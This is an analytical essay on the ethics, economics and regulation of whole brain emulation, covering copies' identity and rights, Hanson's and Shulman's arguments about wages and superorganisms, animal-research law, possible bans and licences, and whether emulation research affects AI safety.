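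Suppose Ruth stole from a client before her scan. Both copies remember doing it. On the bodily view the thief is dead, while on Parfit's view both copies might deserve some of the blame. If the first copy steals again next year, the second has done nothing. Hanson considers it workable, though perhaps not ideal, to hold all copies responsible for what any one of them does, and to let them insure against fines. That seems reasonable for debts, since one copy could otherwise borrow money, pass it to another and delete itself. But it would be unjust to imprison the second copy for a theft it knew nothing about.

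### Owning, pausing, editing and deleting

The company holds Ruth's file, and anyone who has the file can make more copies of her. Hanson warns that thieves who stole a single copy of an emulation could make millions of illicit copies and torture them into working as slaves. The file could also pass legally to a new owner if the company went bankrupt. The law could reduce these risks by letting a company store a file but forbidding it to run or alter the file without permission from the donor or a running copy.

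Hanson advises against treating emulations that are running as property, because slaves and segregated groups are more likely to rebel than people who live and trade with everyone else. If emulations can feel, a better reason is that slavery is wrong.

Pausing a copy amounts to deleting it if nobody ever restarts it. If somebody does, the pause does the copy little harm, though Martin will have grown older in the meantime.

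How serious it is to delete a copy depends on the backups. If the company saves the first copy every evening, deletes it one day at noon and restores it from the previous night's version, the copy has lost a morning. Hanson compares this with drinking too much at a party and forgetting what happened. Someone who thinks that every running copy is a separate person would say that one woman died at noon and another took her place. Hanson's comparison becomes less convincing as the time since the last backup grows. Deleting every copy and backup would be killing on any view that gives emulations the standing of people.

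Editing a copy raises a problem that deleting one doesn't. The company might remove a copy's longing for Martin because it interferes with her work, and she might sincerely thank them afterwards. Her thanks would prove very little, since the edit could have caused them. Consent therefore has to come from the unedited version, before the edit.

The table shows which of these questions arise for each kind of emulation.

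| Question | Generic mouse | Generic human | Individual human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it the same individual as the donor? | No | No | Yes |
| Who gets the donor's property, spouse, debts and past crimes? | No | No | Yes |
| Did the donors consent? | No, mice can't | Yes | Yes |
| Can it vote, and who answers for its crimes? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Will it compete for jobs? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who owns it, and who may pause, edit or delete it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

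### How cheap copies could push wages down

*The Age of Em* is about a world in which people can copy emulations, or "ems", cheaply. Hanson assumes competitive markets with little regulation, and AI that is still less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. His argument about wages goes roughly like this, with invented prices:

1. Ruth's copy can earn $100 an hour as a contract lawyer, and the computer that runs her costs $10 an hour.
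2. An investor offers to lend another copy the money for its computer. The new copy could repay the loan and still find life worth living, so Ruth's copy agrees.
3. The new lawyer needs no childhood or law school, so investors can repeat this as fast as factories can build computers.
4. As more lawyers compete for the same work, their pay falls. Copying continues until pay is close to the lowest amount that any capable lawyer will accept.
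5. Most lawyers would refuse to work all day for little more than the cost of their computer. But a few would accept, and investors can copy those few as often as they like.
6. Copies can retrain for other jobs, so pay falls there too.

If each doubling in the number of lawyers cut their pay by 30%, pay would fall to $40 with about six times as many lawyers and to $10 with nearly 90 times as many. Hanson estimates that nearly all wages would fall to no more than about four times the cost of the hardware by the time scientists had scanned 1,000 people and found 1,000 useful ways to tweak them. Skilled workers would lose most of their extra pay, since they would be as easy to copy as anyone else. He expects employers to hire more lawyers and fewer janitors as a result, according to a passage of the book reproduced on Econlib.

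Living people couldn't survive on such wages. Hanson thinks most of them could still become richer, because total wealth would grow quickly and anyone who owned shares or land would benefit. For those who owned little, he suggests a tax on uploads and copies.

The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing Hanson's book for Econlib (2016), grants that emulation is possible but rejects much of what Hanson concludes from it. Hanson predicts how emulations would behave from how people in general behave, yet he also told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that most would descend from a few hundred highly productive people. Caplan expects employers to choose humble workaholics who never complain, which would make an emulated society much less like a human one than Hanson suggests.

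Caplan also expects employers to use threats. Hanson points out that employers today rarely use pain to motivate workers, but Caplan replies that this is because free workers would quit if threatened. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit, and fear of execution motivated them well. Hanson also argues that low wages would leave little profit in owning slaves. This argument is weak because an owner who got twice as much work from a copy by threatening it would still profit.

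Caplan's third objection is to Hanson's estimate that the economy would double every month. He thinks zoning rules and shortages of natural resources would prevent this, and he is probably right. But even without such growth, wages could fall if the number of copies grew faster than the demand for their work.

### Groups of copies that act as one

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations who are each willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. For example, the company could save one of Ruth's copies when she is rested and alert, start a fresh copy from that moment for each short task, and delete her when she had finished. Every client would get a rested Ruth, and Shulman thinks the method could multiply output severalfold. The group could also train thousands of copies in different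 ways, keep the best and delete the others.

When wages barely cover the cost of a computer, even a modest advantage like this would let the group outbid other emulations for hardware. Copies who refused to die for the group could not afford to run. Shulman concludes that superorganisms could make up most of the population in an unregulated market.

The argument assumes that some people would agree to such a life. Some might agree because they accept Parfit's view and think being deleted is like losing the memory of a morning. Others might agree because they would die for a cause, as soldiers do. The market would therefore favour people who didn't mind deletion, whether or not they were right.

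Such groups could also be politically powerful. A government could test one copy's loyalty exhaustively, staff its police force with duplicates and replace each one before its opinions changed. Shulman thinks such a force could uphold a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. Two rival states could police a treaty with joint teams of copies that each side trusted. But a state of superorganisms might start a war that would destroy 90% of its population, since it could replace them afterwards.

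Copies of one person would share the same blind spots, so a trick that fooled one would probably fool them all. Shulman gives little attention to this risk of relying on them. Hanson notes that a large family of copies might do badly in creative work because it lacked diversity, though clients might like knowing exactly what they were getting.

### If AI does the work first

Hanson's prediction depends on emulations arriving before AI that can do most human work. In his talk *The Age of Em*, Hanson says he asked experienced researchers how far AI had come in 20 years. They typically said 5–10% of the way to human ability, which implied another two to four centuries. AI has since advanced much faster than that, while human emulation still looks decades away. In a later passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson wrote of an economy dominated by AI, perhaps in the form of emulations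 "but perhaps also in more alien forms".

The argument about wages doesn't depend on emulations. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies similar reasoning to AI workers. If their number grows much faster than the supply of physical capital, such as railways, each extra worker adds less output and pay falls. Shulman (2010) also applied his argument to any intelligent software that people can copy, in the Oxford talk *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. Both arguments may therefore be right about copyable workers, but those workers may be AIs rather than emulated people. Ruth's copies would enter a market where AI already set the price of legal work.

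Early emulations would also be expensive. Each would probably need between 10,000 and 40,000 H100 processors, mostly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. At about $2 an hour per processor, one copy of Ruth would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, compared with perhaps $200 for a living lawyer. Running her faster on the same processors would produce more work for the same money, but probably only about five times as much, because the processors must exchange signals at every step. By comparison, an AI model can already draft a 2,000-word memo for a few cents.

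The world has the equivalent of roughly 40 million H100s. If companies devoted 1% of them to emulation, they could run 10 to 40 people. Hanson argues that wages fall towards the cost of running a copy, but at these prices running a copy costs far more than a lawyer earns, so nobody would lose a job to Ruth.

Hardware will get cheaper. If the cost halved every two years, a copy that would cost $40,000 an hour to run today would cost about $200 an hour after 15 years and $20 after 22. If the first human emulation arrives in the late 2040s, as Schons expects, mass copying might be affordable soon afterwards, but not if AI brings the first emulation forward to the early 2030s. Cheaper hardware would also make AI cheaper, so employers would still have little reason to prefer a copied lawyer to an AI.

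Most of the demand for early copies would probably come from people who wanted a particular person back. At $40,000 an hour, Martin would pay about $2 million a year to talk to a copy of his wife for an hour every Sunday. Somebody would have to keep the copy switched off the rest of the week.

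## What might governments and scientists do after a public shock?

Suppose a laboratory announces a well-tested emulation of a mouse, and the next day reporters ask ministers whether anyone may hurt it. The main laws on animal experiments in Britain, the European Union and the United States would not prevent anyone from doing so.

### The law on the day of the announcement

Britain's *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* covers "any living vertebrate other than man" and living cephalopods such as octopuses. An animal counts as living until "the permanent cessation of circulation or the destruction of its brain". The Act would therefore govern how the laboratory treated the original mouse, but would stop applying before the scan was finished. Ministers can extend the Act by order only to more kinds of invertebrate, so protecting software would take a new Act of Parliament.

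The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) also covers only live animals, and it might make an emulated mouse worse off. Member states must ensure that, wherever possible, laboratories use a satisfactory method "not entailing the use of live animals". Once EU law recognises such a method for getting a result, laboratories may not use live animals to get it. If regulators recognised a mouse emulation as a valid way to test painkillers, laboratories would have to run the painful tests on the emulation, with no limit on how often.

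The US Animal Welfare Act excludes even living mice if they are "of the genus Mus, bred for use in research", wording that Congress added in 2002, according to the official text in govinfo's *Title 7—Agriculture*. The Act covers monkeys, "live or dead", but an emulated monkey is arguably neither live nor dead.

Rules on human brain tissue offer little more guidance. American regulations cover stem-cell research, and animal-research rules apply when scientists transplant brain organoids into rodents, but Undark reports that neither addresses the questions specific to organoids. In November 2025 Hank Greely helped run a conference on who should oversee the field. Most attendees seemed to think someone should oversee it, but Greely saw no "obvious consensus" on who or how. Even a good organoid law would probably not cover an emulation, which contains no tissue.

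Laws in some American states would be a further obstacle for an emulated person. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence, animals and inanimate objects. A lawyer for one of Ruth's copies could argue that she isn't artificial intelligence because nobody designed her mind. The state could reply that she is a program running on an inanimate object. If the state won, she probably couldn't own a house, sign a contract or sue the company that ran her. But these laws wouldn't prevent a state from protecting her welfare, since cruelty to dogs is a crime even though dogs aren't legal persons.

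### A ban or a moratorium

In 2021 Metzinger proposed a worldwide moratorium, lasting until 2050, on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. As Chomanski summarises it, the worry is that researchers could unknowingly cause enormous suffering. Unlike a pause in research, such suffering cannot be undone.

By Schons's dates, a moratorium until 2050 would delay the first mouse emulation by 10 to 20 years and the first human one by very little. If the neuroscientists who gave a median date of 2065 for the mouse are right, the moratorium would expire before either was possible.

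Politicians would probably prefer a narrower ban. Cantrell notes in *International response to Dolly* that Senator Bond's 1997 bill did not restrict animal cloning or genome research, and that at least 13 American states had drafted bills against human cloning by that August. A similar ban on emulating people would be politically easy and popular, but it would not protect emulated mice.

Cantrell also argued that a total ban on human cloning would encourage black-market clinics. For emulation, the risk of secret work depends on the stage of the project. Nobody could easily hide the 16,000 microscopes needed to scan a human brain in a year. Chomanski thinks any emulation project would need enough money and staff to make secrecy difficult, and suggests investigators could look for unusual energy use. This is plausible for scanning and for human emulations, which need thousands of processors.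 But a finished mouse emulation would be easier to hide, because it would need only about 20 processors and its one or two terabytes would fit on a portable disk.

A ban would therefore work best if it stopped scanning before the first file exists. If politicians acted only after an emulated mouse had shocked the public, they would be too late, because a file would already exist.

Companies could also move abroad. Chomanski worries about a "race to the bottom", in which governments attract research by narrowing what counts as abuse, and he isn't sure how to prevent it.

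Lawmakers would also have to define what they were banning, and they could easily get the definition wrong. If they defined an emulation as a model of at least 95% of a brain's neurons, a company could avoid the ban by modeling 94%. A ban on conscious software would need a test for consciousness, which nobody has. A ban on all detailed brain models would be harder to evade, but it might also stop doctors from using cruder models to plan epilepsy surgery.

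### Licences and welfare rules

The European directive is a good starting point for a licensing system. Before a project begins, evaluators impartially weigh the likely harm to the animals against the expected benefits. Laboratories must class each procedure by severity, and inspectors make some of their visits without warning. With narrow exceptions, the directive forbids severe pain that is likely to last and cannot be relieved.

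Sandberg's rule is that people should treat an emulation like the animal it copies, which suggests applying the same system to emulated mice. But replacing "animal" with "emulation" in the directive wouldn't work, because several of its protections depend on an animal having one body and one life.

| Rule for living animals | Problem with an emulation | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Use as few animals as possible | One scan allows any number of runs | Limit the number of runs |
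| Don't normally reuse an animal after a severe procedure | A restored backup is always in perfect health | Count each restart as a new animal |
| Inspect the laboratory | The model may be running in a data centre abroad | Keep a tamper-proof log of every run |
| Judge severity by the animal's distress | A damaged emulation may be unable to show any | Monitor the activity that goes with pain in living mice |
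| Decide the animal's future when the procedure ends | Copies may remain on other disks | Name who must keep or delete every copy |

The EU added octopuses and their relatives to its rules on animal research because of scientific evidence that they can feel pain. Adding emulations on the same grounds would be harder, since scientists disagree about what would count as evidence that an emulation can feel pain. Lawmakers would have to act on the possibility that it can.

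Emulated people would need other protections. In a passage Chomanski quotes, Sandberg suggests strict privacy, and legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, since it is "in a sense their physical bodies". Encryption might also help prevent tampering.

Chomanski doubts that central regulators would protect emulations well. Officials could use their power over licences to serve themselves, and he finds little solid evidence that ethics committees protect research subjects. He would prefer emulated people to earn money and hire competing protection agencies, or to choose their citizenship so that governments competed for their taxes. But if an emulated person costs tens of thousands of dollars an hour to run, they will have no money left to pay for protection. In Idaho or Utah, they might also be unable to sign a contract with an agency.

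Emulated animals couldn't hire anyone, so Chomanski would let outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. He concedes that this would give some people a financial interest in finding abuse. His criticism of committees is fair, but the lack of evidence that they work doesn't show that they fail. The lawsuits would also need a law defining abuse, so they would add to welfare rules more than replace them.

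Regulators could practise on emulated insects. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) calls insect emulation an early opportunity to develop ethical guidelines, because people might find it "far too easy to dismiss a human emulation as a nonhuman entity". The paper cites integrated information theory to support the idea that an emulated insect could be conscious. This is odd, because the theory implies that an emulation on an ordinary computer would not be conscious. But the suggestion to develop guidelines with insects doesn't depend on the theory. A committee could test whether it can keep track of thousands of runs of a fly emulation before it has to oversee human ones.

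### Doing nothing

A government could also wait to make rules. Nobody has yet made an emulation that is likely to feel anything, and lawmakers who write rules now would have to guess which methods will succeed. The US Congress never banned human cloning, yet nobody is known to have cloned a human being.

Biology is probably a large part of the reason for that, because cloning fails so often. Emulation wouldn't have this obstacle after the first success, because every copy would work as well as the original. The philosopher John Basl, whom Chomanski quotes, expects researchers without oversight or training to pay less attention to their subjects' welfare. If European governments did nothing, an existing rule could shift painful experiments to emulated mice, which the law wouldn't protect.

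Outsiders would also find it hard to notice neglect. Neighbours may hear a mistreated dog, but an emulation in distress on a rented server would produce only data, which the company could delete.

Combining licences for emulated mammals with a temporary ban on running emulated people looks better than any of the three responses alone. The ban could expire after five years unless lawmakers renewed it, much as the American commission recommended for cloning. Licences would protect the mouse that caused the shock, at least in countries that adopted them.

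### Should anyone speed emulation up?

People who study the risks of AI disagree about whether faster progress in emulation would be good. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that it would probably be safer for emulation to arrive sooner, because computers would be slower and emulations would change the world more gradually. They also thought, with less confidence, that it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understood them, because more emulations would then exist at the start.

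Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favoured open research, and much of their argument depends on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can prevent others from stealing processing time, but it could upset the balance of power between countries if theft is easy. Publishing the software would also be safer if the computers running it were secure.

Their argument about speed still makes sense for human emulation. At today's hardware prices, the world could run very few emulated people, so the effects would be gradual. Each year that hardware gets cheaper before the first success makes a sudden change more likely. The argument applies less well to mice, because a mouse emulation would already be cheap to run.

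*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes an argument for slowing down:

1. A project can't jump from nothing to a complete human emulation. It will first produce partial ones, such as an accurate model of how a patch of cortex learns.
2. AI companies could use a partial model to make their systems more capable.
3. A partial model wouldn't have a person's values or judgement, because those depend on getting nearly everything right.
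4. Emulation is so difficult that most projects will stall part of the way.

The likely result is therefore more powerful AI and no emulated people. A complete emulation might be very useful for making AI safe, but a project to build one would do harm until it was almost finished.

One critic in the discussion of that argument accepts it for projects that aim at a complete emulation, but defends mapping whole brains. The critic thinks the cortex uses much the same learning method throughout, so AI developers could already study it in small samples and would learn little more from a whole-brain map. Human kindness and other innate drives, by contrast, depend on a few thousand distinct groups of neurons elsewhere in the brain. Researchers characterise about ten of these groups a year, so covering them all would take centuries at that pace. Researchers could use a complete map to choose which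 groups to study first, and this might help people build AI with better motives.

According to Wiley, Koene and Sandberg concluded that emulation research might not help AI very much, since researchers could copy a brain without understanding its algorithms. That is plausible for scanning and tracing but less convincing for plasticity, because an emulation can't learn until researchers discover the rules by which synapses change, and an AI company might find those rules very useful.

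*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 assessment, suggests that the stakes in this dispute are small. It forecasts AI able to do most human work within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, with human emulation probably some years later. It roughly estimates that spending $100 million on emulation now would bring that AI forward by about a day and human emulation forward by only about a week.

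The 2026 assessment also rejects the older hope that emulation might help people build safe AI. Salamon expressed that hope in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, while arguing that emulation wouldn't be a stable stopping point. The assessment argues that emulated people would cost far more than AI and would not obviously be more trustworthy, since small errors in the model could change someone's personality as much as drugs do. According to the assessment, there is a good case for early investment only if emulations greatly reduce the danger and a worldwide halt to AI development lasts long enough for emulation to mature, which it describes as unlikely.

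These figures come from multiplying guesses together, but the order of events is probably right. The assessment does not address whether emulations would have moral status, so it is not a reason to delay welfare rules. If AI makes emulation possible within a year or two, lawmakers will have less time to write those rules.

### Could the shock change AI policy?

Any answer is a guess, because there has been no public shock over emulation to learn from. An emulated mouse might persuade people that software can have feelings, and campaigners might then demand protection for chatbots as well, or a ban on anything similar. About two-thirds of Americans with an opinion already support a ban on sentient AI. If politicians wrote a law against "conscious software" with the mouse in mind, it could easily cover AI systems too, unless AI companies persuaded them to limit it to models of real brains.

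A shock caused by AI could also affect work on brain emulation. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine that AI causes a series of catastrophes in the late 2030s, including cyberattacks, drone wars and mass unemployment. A pause in AI development follows. By 2080 a company has emulated flies, mice and monkeys and is preparing to emulate people. Some people in the scenario find this reassuring, because humanity has mostly succeeded in teaching human values to human brains.

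The story is a thought experiment, not a forecast, but it suggests that human emulation could be banned when it would be most useful, during a halt to AI. Politicians would by then be used to banning things, and they might ban emulation along with AI if the public had already recoiled from an emulated mouse.

It seems most likely that governments would add a clause about emulations to an AI bill they were already discussing, and that the companies building AI would carry on much as before.

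### What researchers can do beforehand

Researchers could first agree on what counts as an emulation and how to test one. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025) describes a planned Brain Emulation Challenge, in which organisers create artificial brains and competitors try to reconstruct them from the kind of data a scan would produce. Because the organisers know the right answer, they can score each reconstruction exactly. A method that fails this test probably isn't ready for a real brain, and even one that succeeds could fail there because the data may be missing important molecules.

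The foundation also helps run a $100,000 prize for reading a "non-trivial" memory from a static map of synapses. The organisers are still working out what "non-trivial" should mean, and it would be better to settle that before somebody claims the prize.

Good tests would also protect patients. Jeffrey Brown of the McGovern Institute worries that people could give up their health or their independence for a digital model that isn't really them.

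The reaction to cloning gives mixed support for agreed tests of emulation. DNA evidence made Dolly the sheep harder to dismiss, so a trusted test might strengthen the reaction to a real emulation. But the Raelians' unproven claim to have cloned a human helped bring about Canada's law against human cloning, and a test that journalists understood might stop a false claim about emulation from prompting a law.

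Emulation researchers should publish early because a leak would make them look as if they had something to hide, but the case for early disclosure is weaker than it looks. The Roslin Institute kept Dolly secret until the news leaked. According to Cantrell, on the day Clinton asked for a report on cloning, a campaign group said it had organised 400 religious and health organisations to press for bans. Openness would have given scientists time to explain their plans for medicine, but it might not have changed many minds, since opposition to human cloning was older than Dolly.

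Public consultation has better support, provided it happens before the shock. The American commission produced careful advice, but Clinton had banned federal funding for human cloning three months earlier. A standing panel that included members of the public could study an emulated fly or fish and publish draft rules for emulated mice before anyone had made one. Politicians in a hurry may well use whatever text is available, as the Council of Europe did when it attached its cloning treaty to an existing convention.

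Scientists could also ask donors for more specific consent. Many organoid researchers use cells from people who gave general consent and may not know what became of their cells. Greely thinks controversial research needs more than "a blanket consent". Anyone who donates a brain for mapping should have to say whether a laboratory may ever run a model of it.

The Carboncopies Foundation is writing an ethics framework that could include such a question. The foundation began it partly because people often considered the ethics of AI only after companies had released it. The framework will cover researchers' responsibilities, patients' consent, fair access and the effects on society. The foundation's summary doesn't mention emulated animals, although laboratories will almost certainly make those first.
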